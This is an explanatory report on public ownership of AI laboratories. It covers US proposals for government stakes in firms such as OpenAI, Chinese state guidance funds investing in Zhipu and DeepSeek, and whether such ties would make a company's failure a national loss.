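All of the funds would have trouble raising cash, because fast-growing AI companies usually reinvest their money instead of paying dividends. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Mueller that he expected no normal dividends "for a very long time". Without them, Sanders's fund would have to sell about 5% of its shares each year to make its payments. After ten years, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30%, reducing its voting power. The commission could use its votes to press for dividends, but the laboratories would then have less to spend on research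 and computing. Trump Accounts avoid some of this trouble because children do not need the money until they grow up.

Sanders argues that AI companies trained their models on the work of tens of millions of people, so the public should share the resulting wealth. DeHaven objects that Alaska and Norway filled their funds with revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas AI companies belong to their shareholders. Sanders's argument seems a good reason to give the public something, but it isn't a reason to choose shares, since Congress could tax the companies' profits and send people the money instead. Shares would let the public benefit from a rise in the companies' value before the profits arrive, but the value could fall again.

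Giving the public shares also has political appeal. Polling cited by NOTUS found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Trump said that if people benefited from AI's success "they're going to like it better" (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

### Who would gain control

Sanders's proposal is the only one of these designed to let the public slow AI down. Its commission would have half the votes, enough to block any shareholder resolution. But shareholders rarely vote on when to release a model, so the commission would have to work mainly through the directors it helped choose. With half the votes in every large laboratory, it could also slow them all at once, so each would worry less about rivals racing ahead.

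The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, requires commissioners to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. One of the seven commissioners would be an expert in AI safety. These goals can conflict, since delaying a model might protect the public but weaken the company's finances. The summary does not rank either of those two goals above the other.

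David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, attacked the bill on 5 June. He wrote that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun, and that a government that controlled AI could use it to watch citizens, rewrite history and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. He blamed AI executives for frightening the public with talk of huge job losses, and joked that he could almost support Sanders's proposal as a "stupidity tax".

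The bill offers some protection against this by having Congress supply the list of nominees and limiting each party to four seats. But Joe Kernen, who interviewed Trump for CNBC, noted that the Supreme Court had just let presidents fire officials at agencies other than the Federal Reserve. Unless the courts extended the Federal Reserve's exception to this commission, a president could probably remove members who resisted pressure, making the commission much less independent than its name suggests. Sacks's worry is therefore a serious objection to Sanders's design, but a much weaker one to a fund that holds 5% and cannot vote.

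Such a fund would do little for people who want control over the laboratories. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, dismissed small stakes as "tip money" and, like Sanders, called for 50%. Chaudhry wants the public to have a voice as well as a financial stake, but none of the voluntary proposals settles whether it would have that voice. The government can restrain a laboratory without owning shares in it, as it did that June when it restricted the release of two Anthropic models.

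### Whether the offer was meant to protect OpenAI

Some of OpenAI's competitors suspected that Altman was looking for protection. "It's hard to fail when the government is attached to you," an unnamed person told the Washington Examiner (*Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*, 2026). Mallaby's more specific theory is that investors would see a federal stake as a sign that the government was on Altman's side and would help OpenAI win contracts, which would make it easier for OpenAI to sell shares to the public. He cites a New York Times report that Lutnick had called technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, to ask them to consider Intel when they needed chips.

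OpenAI's shareholders would keep 95% of the company after the donation, so they would break even if the government's involvement led investors to value the whole company about 5.3% more highly. Nolan also points out that giving away a small stake before a stock market listing costs relatively little and earns political goodwill.

OpenAI had reasons to want the federal government's support. Its internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Lichtenberg calls a public stake in companies with losses like these "a bailout in a blazer". That description fits government purchases of shares in a struggling company, but OpenAI would have donated its shares and received no cash. The offer was not a backstop either, since the reports of it include no promise to cover losses. Critics have a better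 case that it could create an implicit guarantee.

Altman began pitching public ownership in early 2025, well before the dispute over guarantees, and he wanted his rivals to give the same percentage. Both facts are evidence against the idea that he wanted special treatment. A government that owned 5% of every laboratory would have little reason to favor OpenAI when awarding contracts. Altman may have believed in sharing the wealth and also seen the benefit to his company. The public evidence isn't enough to separate those motives, and much of the suspicion comes from unnamed people at competing firms.

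Sanders's bill bans using the fund's money to bail out AI companies. Congress could still rescue them with other money, and might face intense pressure to do so if every American received $1,000 a year from shares in the companies. Children's accounts could create similar pressure, because parents would see the balances fall. A design that shares wealth more successfully gives more voters a reason to protect the companies.

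### Equal shares in every laboratory

A non-voting fund that owned the same percentage of every laboratory would remove much of the government's financial reason to favour one of them. Suppose the fund owned 5% of two laboratories, and a government contract moved $10 billion of value from one to the other. Its $500 million gain on one holding would offset its $500 million loss on the other. If it owned 5% of only the laboratory that won the contract, it would gain $500 million.

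A public fund that holds shares in AI laboratories works only if every serious competitor takes part. If joining were voluntary, the government would have a reason to prefer the companies that joined to any that refused. In July 2026, OpenAI might have been the only company to join. New laboratories would stay outside the fund until they gave it shares, and the fund's percentage stakes in different companies would drift apart as those companies issued new stock.

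Even a fund with an equal stake in each company would give the government a reason to protect the industry as a whole. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns on technology policy, worries that the government would hesitate to impose safety rules that could lower the value of its investment. If a rule cut the value of OpenAI and Anthropic by 10%, a fund with 5% of each would lose about $9 billion at their mid-2026 valuations, and Sanders's fund would lose about $91 billion.

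A small stake would add little to the federal government's financial incentive, because the government already collects 21 cents in tax on each additional dollar of taxable corporate profit. A 5% stake would earn it about 4 cents more, and a 50% stake would earn it about 40 cents, nearly twice as much as the tax. By this measure, Sanders's bill would change the government's financial interests far more than Altman's offer would, although the bill would also put people in charge who have a legal duty to protect public safety.

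Politicians may still care more about share prices than about future tax revenue. In his CNBC interview, Trump boasted that the government had made about $70 billion on Intel in eight or nine months and complained that he got no credit for it. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and that an incentive to help AI companies grow would fit Trump's existing preference for light regulation.

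The fund in OpenAI's April paper handles this problem better than the 5% offer because it could also invest in companies that use AI. If a rule forced laboratories to charge less, their customers would gain part of what the laboratories lost, so a fund that owned both would have less reason to oppose the rule. A broad fund would also lose money if an AI accident damaged the wider economy, which would give it some financial reason to support safety rules. A fund that started with donated shares could gradually sell them and buy shares in a wider range of companies, though large sales might depress the price.

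### No agreement by December 2026

Trump told reporters on 5 June that he had spoken to "all" of the AI companies about a partnership with the public and expected to meet them the following week. The Washington Examiner found that nobody had scheduled a meeting and that some companies had not taken part in any such talks. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea. Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis called it a "head-scratcher".

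PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) attributes the denial of talks with Anthropic to an unnamed source who spoke to Reuters, so the denial is weaker evidence than a statement from the company would be. In June, other news organisations had heard the same from people familiar with Anthropic. The company does not seem to oppose public ownership in principle, since its policy proposals had included the possibility of national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI.

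Some of the opposition came from inside the administration. When an interviewer asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, on 16 September whether the government should take stakes in the major AI companies, he replied "I hope not", according to BOL News. Michael pointed out that the companies had already grown into some of the world's largest businesses, and he did not want the government "to get in the middle". Unlike Purser, who defended the government's freedom to regulate, Michael also opposed stronger regulation before companies release their products.

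When TIME asked Trump that autumn about government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might" and said that such deals were "for the country", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. He cited Intel as a model, although the laboratories, like Nvidia, had no comparable grants to convert into shares. OpenAI was by then seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which would make a 5% stake worth $70 billion. Trump had met executives from both laboratories and several other companies at the end of September, and the voluntary agreement they signed covered internal controls, outside audits and security.

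By early December 2026, neither the government nor any AI laboratory had announced a transfer of shares. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* still described the 5% stake as a proposal on 25 November, and Trump's attention had moved to Nvidia. Sanders's bill had not become law either. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) had called it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump could veto the bill, and the companies would fight hard against giving up half of their stock.

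## How Chinese government guidance funds finance AI and chips

In June 2026 a Chinese state fund, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, paid about 1 billion yuan ($150 million) for a small stake in DeepSeek, while US officials were still discussing public stakes in AI laboratories. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, had drawn worldwide attention the year before for its cheap models. State investors from five Chinese cities had put money into its competitor Zhipu in 2025. Part of this money comes through *government guidance funds*, which the state seeds with public money to attract other capital and invest it in favoured industries.

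### How the money reaches a company

A guidance fund starts with seed money from a central ministry, province, city or city district, which usually supplies a minority of the planned capital. State-owned companies and banks add more. Private investors are supposed to provide much of the rest, because the government wants its money to support more investment than a grant would.

Most guidance funds are limited partnerships. The government and the other investors are limited partners, who put up the money and share the profits but do not run the fund. A manager, called the general partner, chooses the companies in return for a yearly fee and a share of the profits. This structure is meant to keep officials from picking companies themselves, but officials still choose the manager and write the rules it works under, and some keep a seat on the committee that approves investments. Many guidance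 funds invest in several smaller funds instead of buying shares in companies. Each smaller fund has its own manager and outside investors, so public money can attract private money to both the guidance fund and the smaller funds.

A fund's rules restrict its investments to an industry and often to a place. Suppose a city puts 1 billion yuan into a 4 billion yuan fund for AI and chips, and requires the manager to invest 1.5 times the city's contribution locally. The manager must invest 1.5 billion yuan in companies based in the city or willing to open a factory or office there. It can invest the other 2.5 billion yuan anywhere in China. The city also collects taxes from the new factory, so it may accept an investment that gives shareholders a poor return. The private partners get none of those taxes, which is one reason they can be hard to recruit.

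Guidance funds usually buy noncontrolling stakes, according to Caixin Global (2020). After several years, the fund manager sells the shares, often when the company lists on a stock exchange, and divides the proceeds among the partners.

A few guidance funds existed in the early 2000s. According to the policy journal American Affairs, they became a major tool of industrial policy around 2014, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for the chip industry. The revised Budget Law, which took effect in 2015, restricted how local governments could borrow and spend outside the official budget. In *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026) argue that this reform led governments to turn to venture capital, meaning investment in young companies in exchange for shares. Using data on all Chinese venture capital deals, they find that government investments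 have multiplied since 2014 and gradually came to grow faster than private ones. Government funds choose much the same industries as private funds but lean more towards manufacturing.

### Why the headline sizes mislead

In *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, a study of Chinese-language sources for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021) counted 1,741 funds by early 2020, with a combined fundraising target of 11 trillion yuan (about $1.55 trillion). Caixin Global put the funds' total value at the end of 2019 at nearly 4.7 trillion yuan. That is roughly 43% of the target, and Caixin described even this sum as "on paper".

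Wei, Ang and Jia counted more than 1,800 funds by 2021 and found that only 26% had met their targets, with inland regions falling especially short. They partly blame a lack of good private partners and good companies to invest in. A poor inland city that announces a semiconductor fund, for example, will struggle to find chip companies to back.

The amount that companies receive is even smaller. Partners often pay in instalments as the manager finds investments, so a fund that has raised 6 billion yuan may have only 3 billion in the bank and have invested 2 billion. "Registered capital" in a Chinese company record normally means the amount the owners have promised to pay, possibly years later. Some funds also invest in other funds, so adding up their sizes counts some of the money twice.

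### The chip fund, the AI fund and the venture capital fund

The central government's largest vehicle is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. It has raised money in three phases, each a separate legal entity. The finance ministry is a leading shareholder in all three, and state-owned banks and companies supply most of the remaining capital.

| Fund | Set up | Headline size | What the figure measures |
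|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, phase one | September 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan | Money raised |
| Big Fund, phase two | October 2019 | 204.2 billion yuan | Registered capital |
| Big Fund, phase three | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan | Registered capital, which shareholders pay over several years |
| National AI industry fund | January 2025 | 60.1 billion yuan | Promised capital, nearly all from phase three of the Big Fund |
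| National venture capital guidance fund | Announced March 2025, launched December 2025 | About 1 trillion yuan | A 20-year target that includes other investors' money |

Private investors play almost no part in the third phase. Six large state-owned banks promised 114 billion yuan, about a third of its capital, and the finance ministry promised 60 billion. The government controls the banks as well, which weakens the idea that state money is attracting private money.

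The Big Fund invests directly in companies such as SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, but its third phase also invests through other funds. Around the end of 2024 it promised 93 billion yuan to one new partnership and 71 billion to another, and in January 2025 it promised 60 billion to the national AI fund. These commitments total 224 billion yuan, about 65% of the third phase's registered capital of 344 billion. Adding the AI fund's 60 billion to that 344 billion would count the same money twice.

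The trillion-yuan figure for the venture capital fund needs the most caution because the central government is providing only 100 billion yuan. The rest has to come from local governments, state-owned companies and private investors who join its regional and smaller funds. The fund is for young companies worth no more than 500 million yuan, so it could not buy shares in Zhipu or DeepSeek today, though it might invest in their successors.

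Central funds such as these answer to ministries in Beijing and have national aims, like replacing foreign chipmaking equipment. Local funds answer to a province or city that wants companies to move there. Many state-owned companies, such as the phone operator China Mobile, also invest on their own account, but they are not guidance funds. They may be looking for a supplier or a profit, and they don't have to meet a fund's quota for local investment. News reports tend to call all three "state-backed investors", but they want different things from a company and would probably behave differently if it got into trouble.

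### Five cities invest in Zhipu

Zhipu, a Beijing company founded in 2019, develops the GLM family of language models. In 2024 it lost about 2.96 billion yuan on revenue of 312 million, mainly because of its research spending. By mid-2025 it needed a lot of outside money, and much of what it raised came from local governments and the companies they own.

| City | Investor | Reported amount in 2025 |
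|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou | Two city and district investment companies, with others | More than 1 billion yuan, March |
| Zhuhai | Huafa Group, a state-owned conglomerate | 500 million yuan, March |
| Chengdu | The city's high-tech zone | 300 million yuan, March |
| Beijing | The city's AI industry fund | 200 million yuan, April |
| Shanghai | State funds | About 1 billion yuan, July |

Caixin Global (2025) names the Hangzhou, Beijing and Shanghai investors. The Zhuhai amount comes from The Standard's *US blacklisted Zhipu AI gets fresh funding from Chinese state firm*, which describes Chinese cities as competing to back promising AI companies. The Chengdu amount comes from B93 Radio. The total is about 3 billion yuan, roughly what Zhipu lost in 2024.

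Here too, the amounts announced and received may differ. Caixin Global reported that Zhipu had raised over 10 billion yuan before Shanghai invested, but the company later reported just over 8.36 billion yuan for all eight funding rounds before its stock market listing. Some of the announced money may have gone to a subsidiary or never arrived.

If the whole 3 billion yuan bought shares at the valuation of about 20 billion that Caixin Global reports for mid-2025, the five cities got around 15% of Zhipu between them. The company's Hong Kong listing on 8 January 2026 would have diluted that to about 14%. This rough estimate leaves out anything state investors bought before 2025, but it is enough to show that no city had a controlling stake. Zhipu's founders and their associates, who have agreed to vote together, held about 33% before the listing. etnet's *Company Information*, a Hong Kong stock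 data page, lists the chairman, Liu Debing, with 20.8% after it.

Before Zhipu listed, its investors could also make the company buy back their shares in some circumstances, a right that ordinary shareholders lack. Accountants treat such a right as a debt, and its growing value added 469 million yuan to Zhipu's 2024 loss. Until the right ended with the listing, it made the investors' position somewhat like a lender's, provided that Zhipu had the cash to pay.

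The state is also an important customer for Zhipu. Installing models on clients' own computers brought in about 85% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2025. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* reports that in the first nine months of that year, 13.6% of installation revenue came from telecommunications companies, which in China are mostly state-owned, and another 29.4% from other public-sector clients. If installation's share of total revenue held, more than a third of Zhipu's revenue came from the state or from industries that the state dominates. Cities can therefore influence Zhipu through contracts as well as shares.

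### DeepSeek gives one state fund different terms

For years DeepSeek took no outside money and relied on its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and his hedge fund. When it sold shares in June 2026, it could set strict terms. Investors had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang managed, accept no voting rights, and promise not to sell for five years.

The national AI fund was the one exception, as it bought its shares in DeepSeek directly, kept its voting rights and was exempt from the five-year ban, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, citing Reuters. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion* (2026) also reports that the fund kept its voting rights. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, invested about ten times as much as the fund but got no voting rights.

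DeepSeek has never published the terms of the national AI fund's investment, so the evidence comes from people who saw the deal and from other companies' filings. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* reports on a filing by a luggage maker that had invested in a different fund holding DeepSeek shares. The price that fund paid implied that DeepSeek was worth 350.88 billion yuan. 郑 (2026) reported for a Hangzhou news site, in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, that the national AI fund invested about 980 million yuan. At that valuation, it bought about 0.28% of DeepSeek.

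State investors supplied about 27% of the money in DeepSeek's second round, in October 2026, up from 2% in June. The company raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion. These figures come from 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The national AI fund reportedly put in another 1 billion yuan, about a thirtieth of the state's contribution. Most of the state money came from state-owned companies investing on their own account. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) lists China Mobile and a unit of the brokerage Citic Securities among the largest contributors, each with about 7.7% of the partnership that holds the new investors' shares.

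That partnership owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, but its 31 new partners have no votes in DeepSeek. A company that Liang controls runs the partnership as general partner, although it holds only 0.0001% of it. Guidance funds use the same legal form to keep governments from interfering with managers, and Liang has used it to keep state-owned companies and the other investors from interfering with him. He holds about 67.42% of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology news site.

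Company records suggest that the national AI fund again invested outside the partnership. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 3.471 million yuan in the second round, but the partnership's 17.265% stake accounts for only 3.439 million of that. The remaining 32,000 yuan or so is about 0.16% of DeepSeek, which at the new valuation would be worth almost exactly 1 billion yuan, the amount the fund reportedly invested. The records don't list the owner of this stake, but the match makes the fund the likely owner. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, a Chinese-language newspaper report, also describes national-level funds as the exception to the rule on votes.

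If so, the fund now holds about 0.4% of DeepSeek, with voting rights. State investors together have paid about 29.5 billion yuan ($4.4 billion) for a claim on just under 5% of the company. The fund's exemption may reflect rules about how it can invest, or a wish to attend shareholder meetings and see information. It is probably not a way to control the company, because a 0.4% vote could never defeat Liang. Beijing has other leverage over DeepSeek, as Washington does over Nvidia, since it writes the AI rules and must approve the Shanghai stock market listing that DeepSeek is preparing.

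The same newspaper reports that some state investors turned down the deal rather than join the partnership structure, although it still puts the state's share of the round at more than a fifth. It doesn't explain their refusal, but a state-owned company that invested billions of yuan with no votes, little information and no early exit would have trouble defending the decision if it lost the money.

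### Does state money help the companies that get it?

In a 2024 working paper, Beraja, Peng and colleagues compared government and private venture capital investments in Chinese AI firms. Their main finding is that government funds back firms that look weaker than the ones private funds choose, but that those firms then grow faster. They judged how promising a firm looked partly by how much software it had produced before the investment. Among firms that received both kinds of funding, 71% got government money first, according to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from Stanford University's centre on the Chinese economy (SCCEI).

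One possible reason private funds follow government investment is that officials find good companies that private investors have missed. A local government may know a hometown firm well, so outsiders can take its investment as a sign that the firm is worth a look. The researchers find that private funds are especially likely to follow when a hometown government invests directly in a firm with a weak record, which fits this explanation.

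Other explanations also fit the evidence. A firm with little software can grow faster because it starts from a small base. A city that invests in a company may also buy its products, as the public sector does from Zhipu, so the growth could come from those contracts rather than from the city's skill at choosing companies. Private investors may follow because they expect the government to protect a company it partly owns. The 71% figure can't be used to tell these explanations apart, and part of it may reflect government funds investing at an earlier stage. The Stanford summary doesn't settle whether the gains in innovation justify the cost.

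Managers of private investment funds are wary of government money. In *Investing with the Government*, Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023) ran a field experiment in which Chinese venture capital and private equity firms rated profiles of hypothetical investors. The researchers varied the investors' features randomly and independently, including government ties, so a lower rating for government investors reflects the tie rather than, say, a difference in size. The firms knew the profiles were invented, but they had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers used the ratings to suggest real investors to them.

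The average firm disliked investors with government ties. The dislike was strongest among the best-performing firms and absent among government-owned firms. In an earlier version of the paper, Colonnelli and colleagues identify political interference in decisions as the main reason for it. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they conclude that, for leading firms, the drawbacks of government investors outweigh the benefit of their political connections.

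The experiment points to a weakness in guidance funds, which depend on managers to choose companies well. If the best managers avoid government money, the funds must use worse managers or state-owned ones, which would help explain the shortage of good partners that Wei and colleagues found. The respondents were fund managers, not AI companies, so the experiment doesn't show that Zhipu or DeepSeek disliked their state investors.

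The two studies' findings are compatible, even though private investors follow the government in one and avoid it in the other. A fund that buys shares in a company after a city has done so does not have to take the city's orders, whereas a manager whose fund gets its money from the city might. DeepSeek took money from state companies without taking their orders, but few other laboratories have had enough eager investors to insist on such terms.

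### A chip plant that never opened

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (HSMC) was an embarrassing failure in China's chip drive. It began in 2017 with a plan for a 128 billion yuan plant that would make chips close to the world's most advanced. A private company with no record in chipmaking held 90% of HSMC, and an investment company owned by Wuhan's Dongxihu district held the other 10%.

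The district paid 200 million yuan for its shares. The private owner had promised 1.8 billion and paid nothing. HSMC still hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, as its chief executive. It also imported an advanced machine for printing chips, held a ceremony for its arrival, and soon pledged it to a bank for a loan of about 580 million yuan. Investment in the project had reached 15.3 billion yuan by the end of 2019, according to an official document, but the project had produced no chips.

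In July 2020 the district admitted that a shortage of money could halt the project. It took over the whole company that November but did not revive it, and by February 2021 managers were telling the remaining staff to resign. The central government refused to accept responsibility. In October 2020 its economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had complained about companies entering the chip industry with no experience, technology or skilled staff, and warned that whoever supported a project would be responsible for it.

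HSMC was mainly a failure by the district government to check the project. The district's investment was small compared with the plan, and it invested through an ordinary investment company instead of a professionally managed guidance fund. A competent manager would probably have noticed that the main shareholder had not paid. But the district had a strong reason not to ask, because just announcing a huge chip plant made its officials look successful.

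### Tsinghua Unigroup loses its owners and keeps its factories

Tsinghua Unigroup was much bigger and had real products. Tsinghua University, a state institution, owned 51% through a holding company, and a firm controlled by Unigroup's chairman, Zhao Weiguo, owned 49%. Zhao borrowed heavily to buy chip companies. The group owned Unisoc, which designs chips for cheap smartphones. It had also joined the Big Fund and Hubei province in founding Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory.

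In November 2020 Unigroup, which owed around 200 billion yuan in total, failed to repay a 1.3 billion yuan bond. Many lenders had assumed that the state would not let a company with its name and its role in the chip industry default. A court began bankruptcy proceedings in July 2021 at a bank's request.

The court approved a restructuring plan in January 2022. A consortium led by two Chinese investment firms, Wise Road Capital and JAC Capital, agreed to supply 60 billion yuan with backing from state investors, and it took control that July. The university and Zhao's firm lost their shares. Creditors had to choose among partial payment in cash, slower repayment, and arrangements that gave them shares. Unisoc and the group's other main businesses kept operating, as did YMTC.

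The government let HSMC fail but kept Unigroup's businesses alive. Unigroup had working chip businesses, with engineers and customers, that would have been hard to rebuild, while HSMC had an unfinished building and a mortgaged machine. Ownership doesn't explain the difference well, since the state university that owned 51% of Unigroup still lost its shares, and the district that ended up owning all of HSMC closed it. Two cases, both famous because they were extreme, can't establish a rule, but they suggest that officials were protecting productive capacity more than investors. The two outcomes gave lenders little reason to expect the state to honour every debt of a company it partly owned.

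### Corruption and the fear of losing money

In the summer of 2022 Chinese anti-corruption investigators detained the Big Fund's general manager, Ding Wenwu, and Lu Jun, who had run the company that managed the fund's investments, along with several of their colleagues. Investigators also detained Zhao. In May 2025 a court convicted him of embezzling state assets, among other crimes, and gave him a suspended death sentence, which in China usually becomes life imprisonment.

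Chip investing gives officials many opportunities for corruption, because few outsiders can judge what a young chip company is worth and a fund's investment can quickly make the company's existing shareholders rich. The government kept using the method after the scandal, launching the Big Fund's third phase less than two years later with slightly more registered capital than the first two phases combined.

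The investigations may have made honest officials more cautious too. An official who loses public money can face an inquiry into whether the loss was bad luck, negligence or theft. Many state investors have protected themselves with redemption clauses, like those Zhipu's investors had. These let an investor demand its money back, usually with interest, if the company misses a target such as listing on a stock exchange by a certain date. The founder must often pay personally if the company can't.

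Suppose a city fund invests 100 million yuan in a company and can demand it back with 8% simple interest a year if the company has not listed after five years. The founder bears most of the risk, because the fund can demand 140 million yuan if the company has not listed by then, and keeps its shares and the gains if the company does well.

Private investors use these clauses too, but state investors have an extra reason to enforce them: an official who fails to claim the money may seem to have given away public property. Shenzhen Capital Group, a large state-backed investor, has taken dozens of companies and founders to court. Founders who can't pay can be put on a public blacklist of debtors that bars them from flying or taking high-speed trains. The clauses make founders less likely to take reckless risks with public money, but they recover little from founders who have nothing left, and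 they discourage people from starting the risky companies that guidance funds exist to finance.

### The 2025 rules on tolerating losses

The State Council tried to change these incentives in January 2025 with new guidelines for government investment funds. The guidelines call on officials to tolerate normal investment risk and to judge a fund over its whole life instead of by one failed company or one bad year. This is realistic for a venture fund. If nine of ten investments of 10 million yuan fail and the tenth returns 200 million, the fund has doubled its money, but an auditor who examined each investment separately would find nine losses.

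The guidelines are also meant to reduce competition between cities. They bar governments from setting up funds to lure companies from elsewhere, and encourage them to reduce or abolish requirements to invest locally. Higher authorities must strictly control new funds set up by county governments, which are the least likely to have good companies nearby.

State-backed investors from five cities put money into Zhipu within six months of the guidelines, without necessarily breaking them. The ban restricts the purposes for which a government can set up a fund, but a city can still buy shares through an existing fund or a state-owned company. Zhuhai's Huafa Group, for example, is a conglomerate, not a guidance fund, so rules for government funds don't directly restrict it.

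The promise to tolerate losses also gives officials limited protection. The guidelines protect those who take normal risks, but investigators decide after a loss which risks were normal. An official who remembers the arrests of 2022 may still prefer a company that other state investors have already backed, or a contract that makes the founder pay for losses.

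## Whether public money turns a firm's failure into a national loss

Chinese officials kept Tsinghua Unigroup's factories running but let a chip plant in Wuhan fail, and the size of the state's shareholding seems to have had little influence on either decision. Horowitz worries that the United States will be different, arguing that the more Washington commits to AI companies now, the harder it will be to leave investors with their losses later.

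For a financial tie to turn a company's failure into a national loss, four things have to be true:

1. The failure would cost the public a great deal.
2. No other company could take over the work.
3. The government could not stick to a refusal to rescue the company.
4. The government's shares, loans or guarantees add to the pressure for a rescue, beyond what the company's size and importance would create anyway.

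The last condition decides the case against government stakes in particular, since Washington rescued AIG in 2008 without owning any of it beforehand.

### What the public would lose

The public can lose money, productive capacity or prestige when a company fails. Money is the easiest to measure. By February 2026 the US government had committed about $10 billion to its equity stakes, roughly what it spends in half a day. Losing all of it would be embarrassing but hardly a national loss. A federal guarantee as large as the one Nvidia gave for OpenAI's Ohio data centre, up to $105 billion, could cost five or six days of spending, which is serious but still something the country could absorb.

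Productive capacity is harder to replace. If Intel's factories closed and its engineers found other work, rebuilding would take years, and money alone would not speed it up much. The loss is national if nobody else in the country can do the work and the country cannot rely on imports. If someone kept the factories open, Intel's shareholders could lose everything without the country losing that capacity.

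A country loses prestige when its government presents a company as a national champion and the company fails. Foreign customers may take the failure as a sign that the country's whole industry is weak. Most of the embarrassment, however, falls on the politicians who made the deal. President Trump has boasted repeatedly about the government's profit on Intel, so a collapse would hurt him more than if the company had only received grants. Political embarrassment is hard to call a national loss, but it may do more than the money at stake to bring about a rescue, because the politicians who would be embarrassed decide whether to rescue the company.

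### Whether another laboratory could take over

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued against a rescue in November 2025, writing that the United States had at least five major companies building frontier models and that if one failed, others would take its place. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, went further and argued that failure is useful, because technology companies are groups of talented people and a collapse sends them to better employers. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, almost every employee threatened to leave for Microsoft.

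A laboratory also has assets besides its staff, and bankruptcy can affect the two differently. A US company can keep operating under court protection while it renegotiates its debts, or it can close and sell what it owns.

| Part of the laboratory | What would probably happen to it | What the country might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Competitors would hire most of them | Teams that work well together, and anyone who moves abroad |
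| Models | A buyer or the lenders would take them over | Little, unless someone stole them during the disorder |
| Chips | Their owners would rent them to other companies | Some of their useful life, if they stood idle |
| Buildings and power supply | New tenants would move in | Time, if construction stopped halfway |
| Services | Customers would switch to a competitor | Some weeks of disruption, or longer for agencies with secure systems |

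OpenAI rents many of its data centres, so its bankruptcy would not by itself take them out of use. The government can also block a sale to a foreign buyer on national security grounds. The models need more protection than the buildings, because thieves can copy them and security staff may be distracted by looking for new jobs. A government could pay to guard the models for a few months without bailing out the company's shareholders or lenders.

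Albergotti also quotes the opposing view of the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who says public backstops "seem like the natural endpoint" if winning the AI race against China is existential. That would justify protecting the country's ability to build advanced models, but not OpenAI in particular while several American competitors can do the same work. Some of them, such as Google DeepMind, belong to companies with large profits from other businesses.

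Sacks's reply is much weaker for Intel, which has no American equal in advanced chipmaking. The most capable buyers of its factories would be foreign, and a sale to American buyers alone might need public money. Of the companies in which the US government has a stake or has discussed taking one, Intel would be the hardest to replace.

### If the companies fall together

Sacks assumed that if one laboratory failed, the others would be healthy. This assumption looks less safe than it did in 2025, because AI companies have invested in one another, guaranteed one another's debts and promised to buy one another's products.

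In its October 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the International Monetary Fund examined 14 such deals made since 2023. They involved about $300 billion of equity investment, $650 billion of debt and $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue, according to Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue*. These sums measure different things, so they should not be added together. About $320 billion of the debt was tied to the companies receiving the investments, including debts the investors had guaranteed. Most of the financing and promised revenue depended on a handful of those companies.

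The IMF calls this danger "wrong-way risk", meaning that an investor's losses come at the same time. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI laboratory, guarantees $20 billion of its debt and expects $40 billion of orders from it. If the laboratory fails, the shares become worthless, the lenders demand up to $20 billion from the chipmaker and the orders disappear. The chipmaker then loses some of the profits it needs to pay on the guarantee.

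Horowitz cites $118 billion as the most Nvidia could owe under all its guarantees, before any recoveries. Nvidia's profit in the latest quarter was $65.3 billion, so at that rate it could pay the full amount with less than six months' profit. But a slump that triggered all the guarantees would also cut Nvidia's sales, and its profits would fall before it had to pay.

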